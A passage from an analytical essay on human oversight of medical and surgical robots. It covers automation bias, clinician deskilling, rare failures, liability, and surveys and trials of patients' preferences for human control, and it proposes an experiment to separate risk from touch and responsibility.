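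h < 0.394e / [0.394e + 0.231(1 − e)]

| Robot's error rate | Oversight helps if the surgeon's error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.17% |
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 15.9% |

A surgeon supervising a reliable robot can improve the result as long as her error rate is below about 1.7 times the robot's. She can be somewhat worse than the robot and still help because she rejects bad suggestions more often than good ones. But each time the robot's error rate halves, hers has to halve too, or her supervision will eventually do more harm than good.

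The calculation assumes that every error is equally harmful, although a surgeon might catch the worst ones more easily. It also assumes that she errs as often after rejecting a good suggestion as after rejecting a bad one. A view that misleads the robot may well mislead her too, which would make her rejections of bad suggestions less useful. The calculation also treats supervision as a single yes or no, whereas a surgeon in a real operation can stop, move the camera and look again.

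The acceptance rates may not carry over to an operating theatre. About 31% of the suggestions in the surgeons' experiment were wrong, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy a robot with that error rate. Surgeons who worked with a better robot would presumably come to trust it and reject fewer of its suggestions, right or wrong. If they rejected only 5% of its wrong suggestions and 1% of its correct ones, the limit for a robot with a 1% error rate would rise to 4.8%. The surgeons would then be less likely to do harm, but even if they made no mistakes of their own, they would prevent only one in 20 of the robot's errors.

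Automation bias also varies greatly between studies. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which used a task outside medicine, 1,592 members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and US military cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, discounting good advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. The surgeons were experts judging a familiar operation, so by that pattern they should have done better. However, their choices put no patient at risk, and a still image gave them little to check a suggestion against.

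### Losing the skill to intervene

A surgeon's own error rate may rise if the robot does most of the work. The best evidence for this concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

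The difference of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the difference. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from cutting, though it is quite close to what a surgeon does when she watches a robot for mistakes.

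In the calculation above, a small loss of skill can determine whether a surgeon reduces errors or adds to them. A robot that errs 1% of the time makes 10 errors per 1,000 suggestions. A surgeon with a 1.5% error rate reduces the total to 9.5, but if her error rate rises to 2%, she increases it to 10.7. A supporter of the performance view could take this as a reason to remove her from the process. But a hospital that let its surgeons get out of practice and then compared them with the robot would give the robot an unfair advantage. A fair trial would need surgeons who still operate regularly.

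Trainees are in a harder position because, as Nordqvist points out, the routine steps they learn on are likely to be the first that robots take over. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a trainee who gets step-by-step prompts may complete a procedure without learning the anatomy or how to manage a failure. It proposes testing whether trainees can still perform once the guidance is turned off. Hospitals could give supervisors the same test every year and reserve some operations for surgeons to do by hand.

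### People and machines together

Human supervision might improve a robot's performance as well as catch its mistakes. *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) compared several ways of steering a robot through model blood vessels, from direct human control to full autonomy. The AI succeeded in 23% of attempts when it worked alone. Several arrangements that combined it with a human operator succeeded in 92–97%, which matched or beat direct control. In the best of these, the operator defined the sections of the route. When the AI did succeed alone, it was among the fastest, so it seems to have handled easy stretches well but struggled to recover from trouble.

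The paper suggests that human involvement may be a lasting part of good performance and not just a stopgap. That is plausible, but this AI failed 77% of the time, so almost any supervisor would improve on it. By the formula above, a surgeon could get 85% of her own decisions wrong and still help. The AI in this experiment was too weak to show whether a person improves a robot that already performs better than she does.

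Studies in which AI advises and a person acts give mixed results. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI assistance improved the overall performance of 28 pathology experts, despite a 7% rate of automation bias. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, a randomised study, surgeons looked for injuries in videos with or without coloured AI overlays. For one video, surgeons without an advanced certificate did better with the overlays, while certified surgeons recognised the injury 70.4% of the time with them and 84.6% without. The drop was not statistically significant. Overlays may distract experts, though this is speculative. If they do, the same assistance could help junior surgeons and hinder senior ones, and a single average would hide both effects.

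### Rare failures and recovery

The simplest objection to the performance view is that tests are too small to find rare failures. To be 95% confident that a robot fails in fewer than 1% of operations, researchers would need 299 operations in a row without a failure. For fewer than one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000. Surgeons in the US remove roughly 700,000 gallbladders a year, so a robot that did all of these operations and failed once in 1,000 would fail about 700 patients a year. Surgeons also fail rarely and unpredictably, but they do not all fail in the same way, while robots running identical software could make the same mistake in every hospital before anyone understood it.

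Robots sometimes stop partway, and someone then has to finish the job. In *Automated Robotic Needle Puncture for Percutaneous Dilatational Tracheostomy* (2026), a robot inserted a needle into the windpipe of a mannequin, the first step in creating an opening for a breathing tube. It stopped partway in 19 of 419 trials because it had lost contact with the control laptop. Stopping was safe in the laboratory, but a patient in intensive care cannot wait long with a half-finished airway. *Portable endovascular disposable robotic assistant (PEDRA) for image-guided peripheral endovascular interventions* reports a similar problem with a robot that works in blood vessels. An oversensitive fail-safe put it into error mode in five of its first ten cases, and the operators finished by hand. An updated version had no malfunctions in the next ten, and all 20 procedures succeeded without complications.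 A hospital that counted only successful procedures would have missed that a person had to finish five of them.

Supporters of the performance view can accept this. If surgeons save patients by taking over by hand, a good trial will show it, and the hospital should keep someone there who can do so. But a surgeon on standby doesn't have to approve each cut. The formula counts against a surgeon who keeps rejecting good suggestions, but not against one who waits until the robot stops. Standing by may be dull, and loss of skill matters most in that role.

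### Accountability and better-designed oversight

Patients also want someone to answer for the result. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from SAGES, a society of surgeons, lists automation bias among the risks of using AI in surgery. Making the surgeon responsible does not prevent this bias and could make it worse. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A surgeon who knows this has a reason to accept a suggestion she doubts. Liability would protect patients better if courts asked whether the surgeon had examined the suggestion properly, and if manufacturers answered for errors that no supervisor could have caught.

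Stronger oversight is possible, and the 60.6% figure comes from one way of presenting suggestions. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Surgeons might therefore correct a robot more often if they could redirect it with one gesture than if they had to restart the plan. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* recommends showing how uncertain the software is, avoiding displays that look like permission to cut, and letting surgeons hide the overlay and record disagreement.

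Such changes could greatly reduce errors. If a surgeon and a robot each had a 1% error rate, and the surgeon caught 80% of the robot's wrong suggestions and rejected only 5% of its correct ones, errors would fall from the robot's 10 per 1,000 decisions to 2.6. No study has shown that better design achieves this in surgery, and improvements can have drawbacks. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI that withheld its advice when its confidence was low. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led clinicians to miss more cases, perhaps because they took the lack of advice to mean that nothing was wrong.

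### A safe operation that the patient refuses

Patients are entitled to refuse any treatment, including surgery by a robot that has outperformed surgeons in tests. If the robot injures fewer bile ducts, the surgeon should explain this to the patient. If she still wants a surgeon to operate by hand, her surgeon should either do so or refer her to someone with more practice at it. She may value a person's involvement for reasons other than safety that no trial measures, like the Catalan patients who looked forward to a nurse's visit.

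Her claim is weaker if she accepts the robot but insists that the surgeon approve every cut, even though good trials have shown that the approvals cause injuries. Surgeons don't have to offer a version of an operation they know is worse. The surgeon could still stay in the room, watch the screen and take over if the robot stopped. That might be all she wanted, but to find out, he would have to ask what she expected the approvals to do for her.

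## Whether risk explains what patients want

A patient may want a surgeon to approve a robot's every cut because she expects this to prevent injuries. She may also dislike the thought of a machine handling her body, doubt that software can judge her case, or want someone to be accountable for the result. If danger is her main reason, she should care less about oversight once she believes the robot is as safe as the surgeon, and she should want almost none for a task that cannot hurt her. Several surveys allow a rough test of this, although most were designed to answer other questions and few respondents needed the care they were judging.

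### An equally safe hip replacement

In *Robot-assisted surgery and artificial intelligence-based tumour diagnostics*, Hölgyesi, Zrubka and colleagues (2024) asked 1,400 Hungarians aged 40 and over to imagine needing a new hip. The respondents came from a commercial online panel in July 2021, with quotas to match the population by sex, age, education and type of residence. They could choose an operation performed mainly by a surgeon or one in which a robot carried out some phases entirely by itself. A doctor could switch the robot off at any time and take over if something went wrong. The researchers told respondents that the two methods were equally safe and gave the same results.

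More respondents chose the robot (54.4%) than the surgeon (45.6%). With 1,400 respondents, that lead is too large to be chance, but it is small enough that many people may not have minded which method they got, since they had been told the two were equal. However, about two-thirds of each group said they would pay to switch if they were given the method they had rejected (67.2% of those who wanted the surgeon and 68.8% of those who wanted the robot). The average offers were €179 and €170, respectively. A few very large sums pulled up these averages, and the median offer in both groups was between €28 and €84.

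After the researchers adjusted for income, age and other characteristics, people who preferred the robot offered about €45 less than people who preferred the surgeon. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the regression left out the usual constant term, which can distort such estimates. The result is therefore weak evidence that supporters of the surgeon felt more strongly.

About 31% of the whole sample chose the surgeon and would have paid to get one, even though the robot was described as no more dangerous. Danger cannot be their reason if they believed that description, but they may not have. One line in a questionnaire will not necessarily change the mind of someone who thinks robots are unsafe, and the survey did not measure how safe respondents thought each method was. Among people with higher education, 64% chose the robot, against 44% of those in the lowest education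 group. Better-educated respondents may have been more willing to accept the claim of equal safety, or they may have liked the technology more.

The survey is also limited evidence about oversight, because a doctor was in charge in both options. The 45.6% wanted a person to do most of the work, which is a stronger demand than wanting a person to supervise. The other 54.4% accepted a robot with a doctor ready to take over, and might have refused the same robot without one. The survey would have needed a third option, with no doctor in the room, to test whether equal safety reduces the demand for a supervisor.

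### Touch, intimacy and judgement

The same Hungarian respondents were much less willing to accept an AI program for diagnosis than a robot for hip surgery, although the AI would never touch them. In a second scenario, a scan before the hip operation had revealed a possible tumour, and respondents chose whether a radiologist or an AI program should decide if it was malignant. Only 33.6% chose the AI. From the totals that Hölgyesi and colleagues report, one can calculate that 426 people accepted the robot for their hip but wanted a radiologist for the scan, while only 134 wanted a surgeon for their hip and the AI for the scan.

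If people mainly objected to machines touching them, more of them should have switched in the other direction. They may have been more reluctant to give up human judgement than human hands. But a missed cancer is also more frightening than a poorly fitted hip, and this time the researchers didn't promise equal accuracy or mention a doctor who could step in. The same ambiguity applies to the Vanderbilt patients, who were more reluctant to let a robot make disabling decisions than to let it move the instruments.

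Surveys of everyday tasks offer more contrasts. In *Preferences and Expectations for Home Robot Tasks*, Yoo and Kim (2024) asked 400 South Koreans to rate from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to use a home robot for each of 40 tasks. Half were in their 20s or 30s, and half were in their 50s or 60s. The figures below are averages of the two age groups.

| Task for the robot | Willingness to use it |
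|---|---|
| Calling a doctor or the emergency services | 4.4 |
| Reminding the person to take medicine | 4.2 |
| Deciding on medication | 3.5 |
| Help with eating | 3.3 |
| Bathing | 3.0 |
| Getting dressed | 2.9 |
| Shaving | 2.6 |

Perceived risk does not explain this order well. Calling an ambulance scored highest, although someone could die if the robot failed to do it. People were less willing to let a robot dress them than to let it decide on their medication, although putting a jumper on badly does little harm. The need for judgement may explain why medication reminders and medication decisions scored differently, even though both could involve the same tablets. Intimacy may explain the low scores for bathing and dressing. The high score for the emergency call does not show that people would trust a robot to handle an emergency, because the robot's job is to fetch a human.

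Need is another possible explanation. Yoo and Kim wanted respondents to consider their own living conditions realistically, and a healthy 30-year-old has little need for a robot to shave him. Older respondents rated help with walking 3.6 and younger ones rated it 3.1, probably because more of the older respondents could imagine needing it. Wording also mattered, since personal care as a general category scored 3.56, higher than any of its seven tasks. People may approve of robots for "personal care" until they picture a specific task, such as shaving.

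Care can matter to people even when it is unlikely to involve injury or undressing. In the study by Yang and colleagues, for instance, participants most often wanted to steer the robot themselves when it played board games with an ill mother.

In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) showed videos of four robots that differ in danger and in physical contact with patients to 298 people with healthcare jobs or affiliations in the United States, Mexico and Chile. These participants were not patients, and they partly judged whether a robot would help them at work. On a seven-point scale, the US group's average overall ratings were 6.1 for an exoskeleton that helps patients walk, 5.8 for a cart that delivers supplies, 5.7 for a robot that measures vital signs and 5.5 for one that lifts patients into bed. The group from Mexico and Chile also liked the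 exoskeleton best, but rated the other three almost equally.

Both the exoskeleton and the lifting robot hold the patient's body, and either could let her fall, so neither touch nor danger obviously explains why one was rated better than the other. Londoño and colleagues suggest that people see an exoskeleton as supporting the patient's own movement and a lifting robot as moving her. If so, the patient's control would matter more than the amount of contact. But the differences between robots were small. The type of robot accounted for at most 1.6% of the variation in ratings on measures such as usefulness, willingness to use the robot and ethical acceptability.

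The written comments fit less well with the idea that patients want more oversight when a task is more dangerous. Participants often mentioned injury when they discussed the lifting robot, but themes of human contact and oversight came up more with the vital-signs robot and the supply cart. The researchers put contact and oversight in a single category, which doesn't separate remarks that patients would miss the nurse's company from demands that someone check the readings. Danger still led some people to want human supervision. One participant complained that the lifting robot would save little time because she would have to stand there and make sure it moved the patient correctly.

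Intimacy does not always count against a robot, either. Some of these healthcare workers thought that robotic help with moving could protect patients' dignity by sparing them from feeling exposed in front of others. In a smaller study, *Robots in healthcare as envisioned by care professionals*, Soljacic, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 people, including doctors, social workers and chaplains. The interviewees wanted humans to remain the main carers but did not reserve any kind of care for them, even emotional or spiritual support. Two patients who need the same help with washing could therefore disagree about whether they want it from a robot or a human, for reasons unrelated to safety.

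### Who answers for the harm

Some people may want a human in charge so that they know whom to hold responsible. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2022) reports the iRobotSurgeon survey, in which 2,191 people from 78 countries read five stories about operations that harmed a patient. The researchers recruited respondents through social media and Amazon Mechanical Turk during 2020. Respondents picked whoever they thought was most responsible in each story, and the robot made more of the decisions in the later stories.

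| What happened | Who made the decisions | Most often blamed |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon operating remotely cut a major blood vessel | Surgeon | The remote surgeon (68%) |
| A robotic telescope gave the surgeon wrong information, and a vessel was cut | Surgeon | Manufacturer (70%) |
| A robot misplaced a spinal screw, although the surgeon had programmed it correctly | Surgeon chose and planned the operation; robot carried it out | Manufacturer (63%) |
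| A robot replaced a hip as planned, but the patient's pain got worse | Surgeon recommended surgery; robot planned it and carried it out | Surgeon (46%) |
| A robot could not manage a complication during a cancer operation that it had devised | Robot | Manufacturer (37%) |

Blame did not shift steadily from the surgeon to the manufacturer as the robot took over. The surgeon was blamed by 24% for the misplaced screw, 46% for the painful hip and 33% for the cancer operation (calculated from the published totals). Respondents seem to have blamed whoever they thought had made a mistake. The screw robot malfunctioned, so they blamed its maker. The hip robot worked as intended, so the most obvious error was the surgeon's advice to operate. The injuries also differed, from worse pain to paralysis, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of autonomy on blame.

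The researchers emphasise that a third of respondents blamed the surgeon for the cancer operation, even though he had no part in the decisions. They see a risk that surgeons will become a "moral crumple zone", a term for people who take the blame when a machine they barely control fails. The finding is weaker than it sounds, because a surgeon in the story refers the patient for the robot's operation, and someone could reasonably think he should not have.

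For the cancer operation, no party received a majority of the blame. A patient who cannot tell who would be held responsible for a robot's mistake has a reason to want a surgeon in charge, even if the robot rarely makes mistakes. But Jamjoom and colleagues asked only about blame after the harm was done, not whether respondents wanted a surgeon there or whether a manufacturer's promise to pay for any injury would have satisfied them equally well.

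A Danish choice experiment looked at responsibility before anything had gone wrong, though for AI software and not for robots. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, gave 1,027 adults 12 choices each. Every choice was between three AI systems that a hospital might use to diagnose or treat them, with the option of rejecting all three. The systems differed in six features. From the choices, the researchers estimated how appealing each version of a feature was, and then how much the feature mattered:

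importance of a feature = gap between its most and least appealing versions / sum of the gaps for all six features

Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, repeated the experiment with 596 people in Singapore.

| Feature | Importance in Denmark | Importance in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the doctor or the AI system is responsible | 46.8% | 31.5% |
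| How well someone can explain the AI's decision | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Whether anyone has tested it for discrimination | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| How it performs compared with a doctor | 6.6% | about 9% |
| Whether it is used for severe diseases | 1.5% | about 11% |
| Whether it suggests a diagnosis or a treatment | 3.0% | about 5% |

In Denmark, responsibility counted about 30 times as much as the severity of the disease, but this is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that risk drives the demand for human control. Respondents compared an AI that handled only less severe diseases with one that handled both kinds, rather than a minor disease with a severe one. The experiment also estimated separate weights for responsibility and severity, while the graded view is that responsibility matters more when the disease is severe. A Dane might not mind an AI diagnosing cancer as long as a doctor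 is responsible, and might not care who is responsible when it diagnoses a cold. Severity could then get a low weight overall even though it determined whether she wanted a doctor to be responsible.

Performance carried little weight in people's choices partly because every AI in the experiment was at least as good as a doctor. Danes generally preferred an AI that only matched a doctor, with the doctor responsible, to a much better one that was responsible for itself. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people want doctors in charge only to get better results.

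Responsibility is not quite the same as oversight, though, since a doctor can be responsible for a decision she signed without reading. Respondents may have assumed that a doctor who would get the blame would check the AI's work carefully, in which case they were still partly asking for safety. Ploug and colleagues did not ask what respondents expected a responsible doctor to do. They found that people with a chronic illness or a recent hospital stay gave the features much the same weights as everyone else, so the result is less likely to reflect only the views of healthy people.

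### Trust and the stakes

*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) compared risk with trust across 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to reading bedtime stories. The 992 usable responses came from Mechanical Turk, and each respondent judged one task. About half imagined doing the task themselves, and the rest imagined asking someone else, such as an expert, to do it. All respondents answered questions about the task and then chose how much of it to give to an AI, on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (all of it). None of the 100 tasks had an average rating close to full automation.

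Trust in the AI's ability was the best predictor of delegation, with a correlation of 0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for tasks they would give to someone else. For tasks they would give to someone else, the correlations with three measures of risk were between −0.11 and −0.14, and none remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Based on the squared correlations, trust can account for about 35% of the variation in delegation of these tasks, and each measure of risk for less than 2%.

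The results don't clearly show that trust matters more than risk, because the trust question was partly about risk. It covered whether the AI would reliably complete the task, which is close to how likely it is to fail. The risk questions covered the task no matter who did it, such as how much damage a failure would cause. People presumably consider both when deciding whether to let a machine do something, but the results suggest that respondents paid more attention to the chance that the AI would fail than to how bad the failure would be.

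The results for the medical tasks weakly suggest that stakes matter too. For each combination below, about five people said how much they would delegate to an AI.

| Disease | Making the diagnosis | Planning treatment | Explaining both to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Depression | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Cancer | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

People wanted less AI for cancer than for flu, as the graded view predicts. But they also wanted less AI for explaining a diagnosis than for making it, although a wrong diagnosis is usually more dangerous than a clumsy explanation. Across all the tasks, respondents tended to rate AI as less suitable for those that required more social skill (a correlation of about −0.3). Few people judged each medical task, so the individual figures are unreliable, but the disease and whether the task involves talking to the patient probably both make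 some difference.

An experiment with a working robot produced an even less consistent pattern. Chanseau, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2019), in *How does peoples’ perception of control depend on the criticality*, invited 50 people to a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. The robot did four tasks with each person, once making its own decisions and once following the person's. The researchers chose two tasks that people considered critical, meaning it was important to do them safely, correctly and with attention to detail. These were booking a blood test and, less obviously, carrying biscuits to guests, since broken biscuits can't be repaired. The other two were building a Lego figure and dancing.

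For the blood test, 84% preferred to choose the appointment themselves, and some felt infantilised when the robot chose it for them. Almost as many, 78%, wanted to control when the robot showed the next Lego instruction, even though a mistake there would have done no harm. When the robot brought biscuits from the kitchen, most people preferred it to find its own way. Guiding it meant calling out "left", "right" and "stop" for the whole trip. (The results section reports the 78% majority for this task as preferring to guide the robot, but the abstract and the participants' reasons indicate that the labels are swapped.)

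The importance of the task does not explain these choices. People wanted to decide when to see a doctor because it was their own appointment, and they were happy to hand over a tedious task even though they thought it mattered. A general questionnaire about how much they liked being in control did not predict their preferences. "Control" also meant something different in each task, so a patient who wants to pick the date of her operation may not want to direct the robot during it.

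An earlier paper by the same group, Chanseau, Dautenhahn and colleagues' *Does the appearance of a robot influence people's perception of task criticality?*, gives another reason to distinguish trust from stakes. In that study, the robot's appearance affected whether people expected it to do a task correctly, but not how critical they thought the task was. A hospital could perhaps make patients less worried about a robot by changing its casing, without making anything safer.

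### An experiment to separate the reasons

None of these studies alone can show why people want oversight. The Hungarian survey held stated safety constant, but it kept a doctor in charge throughout, and its answers could reflect either dislike of robots or disbelief in the stated safety. Comparisons between tasks can show that danger does not explain the whole ranking, but they cannot separate the effects of danger, touch, intimacy and need, because shaving differs from a medicine reminder in all four. The Danish experiment varied responsibility independently of the other features, but it did not involve touch or report whether severity changed how much people wanted a doctor to be responsible.

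A better experiment would keep the task almost the same and change one fact at a time. Suppose a hospital robot brings a patient a medicated skin patch. In half of the descriptions the patch contains a vitamin, and in the other half it contains a strong opioid that could stop her breathing if the dose were wrong. The robot either leaves the patch on a tray for her to put on or sticks it to her back itself. Each description also includes one of five arrangements:

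- nobody watches the robot
- a nurse reads its record that evening
- a nurse watches by video and can stop it
- a nurse stands in the room and can stop it
- a nurse sits with the patient but does not know how to stop the robot

That makes 20 versions (2 × 2 × 5). Researchers would assign them at random and ask participants how acceptable each one was, from 0 to 10. The last arrangement would show how much of a nurse's value comes from her company and how much from her ability to intervene. If the versions also varied whether the nurse or the manufacturer would answer for a mistake, the experiment could test the effect of responsibility separately.

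To compare having a nurse in the room who can stop the robot with having nobody, researchers could estimate

acceptability = a + b × R + c × T + d × N + e × (R × N) + f × (T × N)

R is 1 for the opioid patch and 0 for the vitamin patch. T is 1 if the robot touches the patient, and N is 1 if the nurse is there. d is how much the nurse adds with the vitamin patch when the robot does not touch the patient. e is how much more she adds with the opioid patch, and f is how much more she adds when the robot touches the patient.

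Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nurse raises the score for leaving the vitamin patch on the tray from 7 to 8, and for leaving the opioid patch there from 3 to 7. Then d, the gain for the vitamin patch, is 1, and e, the extra gain for the opioid patch, is 3, which would strongly support the graded view. If she raised both scores by three points, d would be 3 and e would be 0, and people would want her there whatever the risk. A large f would mean that touch was an important reason for wanting her.

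The experiment would need four times as many respondents as an ordinary comparison to be equally precise, because it would estimate a difference between two differences rather than a single difference. If scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points and each person judged one description, researchers would need about 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between the two differences. Testing every form of oversight, rather than just one, would take more people. A study of this size is still feasible. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 3,000 people in the United States and varied clinician oversight alongside the AI's performance, the quality of its data and its governance. A similar survey about robots could also make respondents wait longer for a nurse, so that asking for one had a drawback.

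Researchers should also ask every participant how likely they thought the robot was to harm the patient. Some people will assume that a robot that touches her is more dangerous, whatever the description says, and without this question researchers would mistake their fear of harm for a dislike of touch. The sample should include people who already use such patches, since they know what a mistake could do to them. Researchers could repeat the vitamin half of the study in a hospital with a real robot, because a misplaced vitamin patch can hardly hurt anyone, but the opioid half would still have to use written descriptions.

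## Whether preferences hold after patients meet the robot

Patients who say in a survey that they want a nurse beside the robot may change their minds after it draws their blood painlessly, or may want the nurse more if it misses the vein. Hospitals that use surveys to plan oversight therefore need to know how long these preferences last, and trials with real robots give some idea.

### What patients think the robot does

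Some answers may change because patients misunderstand what the robot does. Watkins, Skaggs and Mikhail (2026), in *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, surveyed 116 spine patients at a Los Angeles hospital, 101 attending a first consultation and 15 who had already had robot-assisted surgery. Today's spine robots mostly help plan the operation and guide the surgeon's instruments, for instance when placing screws. Yet 51.7% of the patients thought a robot could perform most of the operation, and 17.2% thought it could perform all of it.

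The question was "How much of the surgery do you think can be performed by the robot?" Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that "performed" could mean physical assistance or independent decisions. "Can" is also unclear, since a patient may have been thinking of what robots will soon be able to do. Some patients were certainly confused, because three of the 15 who had had a robot-assisted operation did not know whether the surgeon had used a robot.

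In the survey, 56.0% of patients were somewhat or very comfortable with robotics in surgery, 31.9% were neutral and 12.1% were uncomfortable. Patients then chose between otherwise identical operations, with and without a robot, offered by surgeons they trusted. Most (73.3%) picked "No preference – depends on other factors", while 15.5% chose the robot and 11.2% chose surgery without it.

None of these questions was about oversight, and it would be risky to infer patients' views on it from their answers. A patient who is comfortable with a robot doing the whole operation accepts far more autonomy than one who imagines it only guiding the surgeon's drill, but both would give the same answer. Another patient may reject the robot because she wants a surgeon in control, not realizing that one would be. If the surgeon explained the robot properly, she could accept it while still wanting the surgeon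 in control.

Watkins and colleagues recommend that surgeons explain who chooses a screw's path, how the robot guides it, and how the surgeon checks it. They recommend then asking the patient to describe those roles. Researchers could do the same before asking people how much oversight they want.

Of the 15 patients who responded after robot-assisted surgery, 73% were very comfortable with robotics, compared with 23% of those at a first consultation, and none preferred surgery without a robot. Some of the Vanderbilt patients also gave earlier robotic surgery as a reason for accepting a semi-autonomous robot. But the Los Angeles team had tried to contact 59 patients after surgery, and 44 did not answer. Depending on what those 44 thought, the share who were very comfortable could be anywhere from 19% (11 of 59) to 93% (55 of 59). Eight of the 15 also still thought that a robot could do most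 or all of the operation, so surgery had not clearly corrected that misunderstanding.

### A robot dog with a clinician on its screen

In *Assessment of the Acceptability and Feasibility of Using Mobile Robotic Systems*, Chai, Dadabhoy and colleagues (2021) combined a public survey with a hospital trial. In August 2020, they asked 1,000 US adults how useful a robot would be for six hospital tasks. They deliberately did not show or describe the robot.

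| Task | Somewhat or extremely useful |
|---|---|
| Measuring vital signs without contact | 76.3% |
| Turning a patient in bed | 74.2% |
| Enabling an interview by video | 66.0% |
| Taking a nose or mouth swab | 49.9% |
| Drawing blood | 41.6% |
| Placing an intravenous catheter | 38.7% |

The two tasks involving needles came last, as one would expect if perceived risk matters. However, people may consider a robot useful and still not want it near them, and the survey did not mention who would supervise it. When respondents considered the same tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic, the share who called a robot extremely useful for drawing blood rose from 16.7% to 21.5%. The pandemic gave them a better reason to use the robot without making it any safer.

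Chai and colleagues tested a four-legged robot called Dr Spot with 40 medically stable patients in the emergency department of a Boston hospital. A clinician steered the robot to each patient and asked about their symptoms through a tablet mounted on it. Afterwards, 92.5% of the patients were satisfied with the robot, and the same percentage would be willing to interact with such a robot in future. The interaction with the clinician satisfied 85.0%, and 82.5% found it as satisfactory as meeting in person.

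These patients were talking to a person throughout. The trial shows that they accepted a video call on a robot steered by a clinician, which is a form of teleoperation, but not that they would let a robot assess them by itself. The headline of Jercich's news report, *Patients like robots for care delivery, MIT and BWH researchers find*, is therefore too broad.

The trial also does not show that meeting the robot raised approval from 66.0% to 92.5%. The survey and the trial involved different people, and finding a robot "useful" is different from being "satisfied" with it. The 92.5% also excludes 11 of the 51 patients invited, ten who did not consent and one who dropped out because of a technical problem. The 37 satisfied patients were 73% of everyone invited.

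### Liking the robot but preferring a person

People can be satisfied with a robot and still prefer a human. Bruchhof, Alvesson and colleagues (2026), in *User Experiences With a Social Robot for Cardiometabolic Risk Assessment*, interviewed 13 residents of disadvantaged neighbourhoods in Uppsala, Sweden. Furhat, a talking robotic head, had just asked each of them a standard set of questions about their risk of diabetes. None had dealt with a robot before. Most enjoyed the experience, found the robot nonjudgmental and would recommend it, but most would still have preferred a human to do the screening.

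Many of their reasons were practical. The robot spoke simple Swedish, which was a second language for all of them. A person could have slowed down, translated a question or answered one of theirs, whereas Furhat could only ask the questions programmed into it. Some people found talking to a robot stressful because it was new. Others wanted some sign of emotion, including a 59-year-old man who said that "the robot has no feelings, only data".

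A robot that spoke Arabic and answered questions would remove some of these objections, and practice might remove others. Bruchhof and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trust in a robot grew over time, and they suggest that repeated screenings could have the same effect. But they tested only one meeting, and the man who missed human feeling might miss it just as much after several more.

A technician sat at the other end of the room and helped participants when they asked. In one session the robot could not register the participant's voice, so the technician typed in the answers without the participant noticing, and that person judged a robot that seemed to work better than it did.

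Some participants disliked answering sensitive questions, such as those about weight, in front of the technician, and they suggested putting the robot in a small room with no staff. A 52-year-old woman was comfortable with the robot because she was usually afraid to speak to people in a language she didn't know. So people can prefer a human to ask the questions and still not want one listening while a robot asks them. Asking people in a survey only whether they want "a human involved" would not reveal this difference.

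### Letting a robot draw blood

Blood drawing is a better test of whether experience removes fear, because a robot puts a needle into the patient's arm. In August 2026 the FDA authorised Aletta, the first standalone robot that can draw blood without hands-on operation. The patient or a supervisor presses a button, and the robot finds a vein by ultrasound, inserts the needle, fills the tubes and puts on a bandage. If the patient moves too much, the needle detaches and the draw stops. A supervisor trained in drawing blood must start each session and remain available, but may oversee three robots at once.

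The main trial took place in three Dutch outpatient departments in 2025, according to epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026), a digest for clinicians. The robot examined 1,743 patients, found no suitable vein in 110 and tried to draw blood from the other 1,633. Its first attempt succeeded in 94.5% of those 1,633. Adverse events, all mild, occurred in 0.6% of draws, or about ten people. The Pathologist's *Robotic Phlebotomy Rivals Human Care* (2026) gives fainting reactions and minor bruising as examples.

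JUCM's *Blood Drawing Robot Rarely Misses. Patients Seem To Like It* reports that after a robot drew their blood, 46.8% of patients preferred the robot to a person and 34.9% had no preference. The remaining 18% would rather have a person next time. Some reports combine the first two groups into an 82% approval rate, which is a fair measure of tolerance but obscures that fewer than half preferred the robot.

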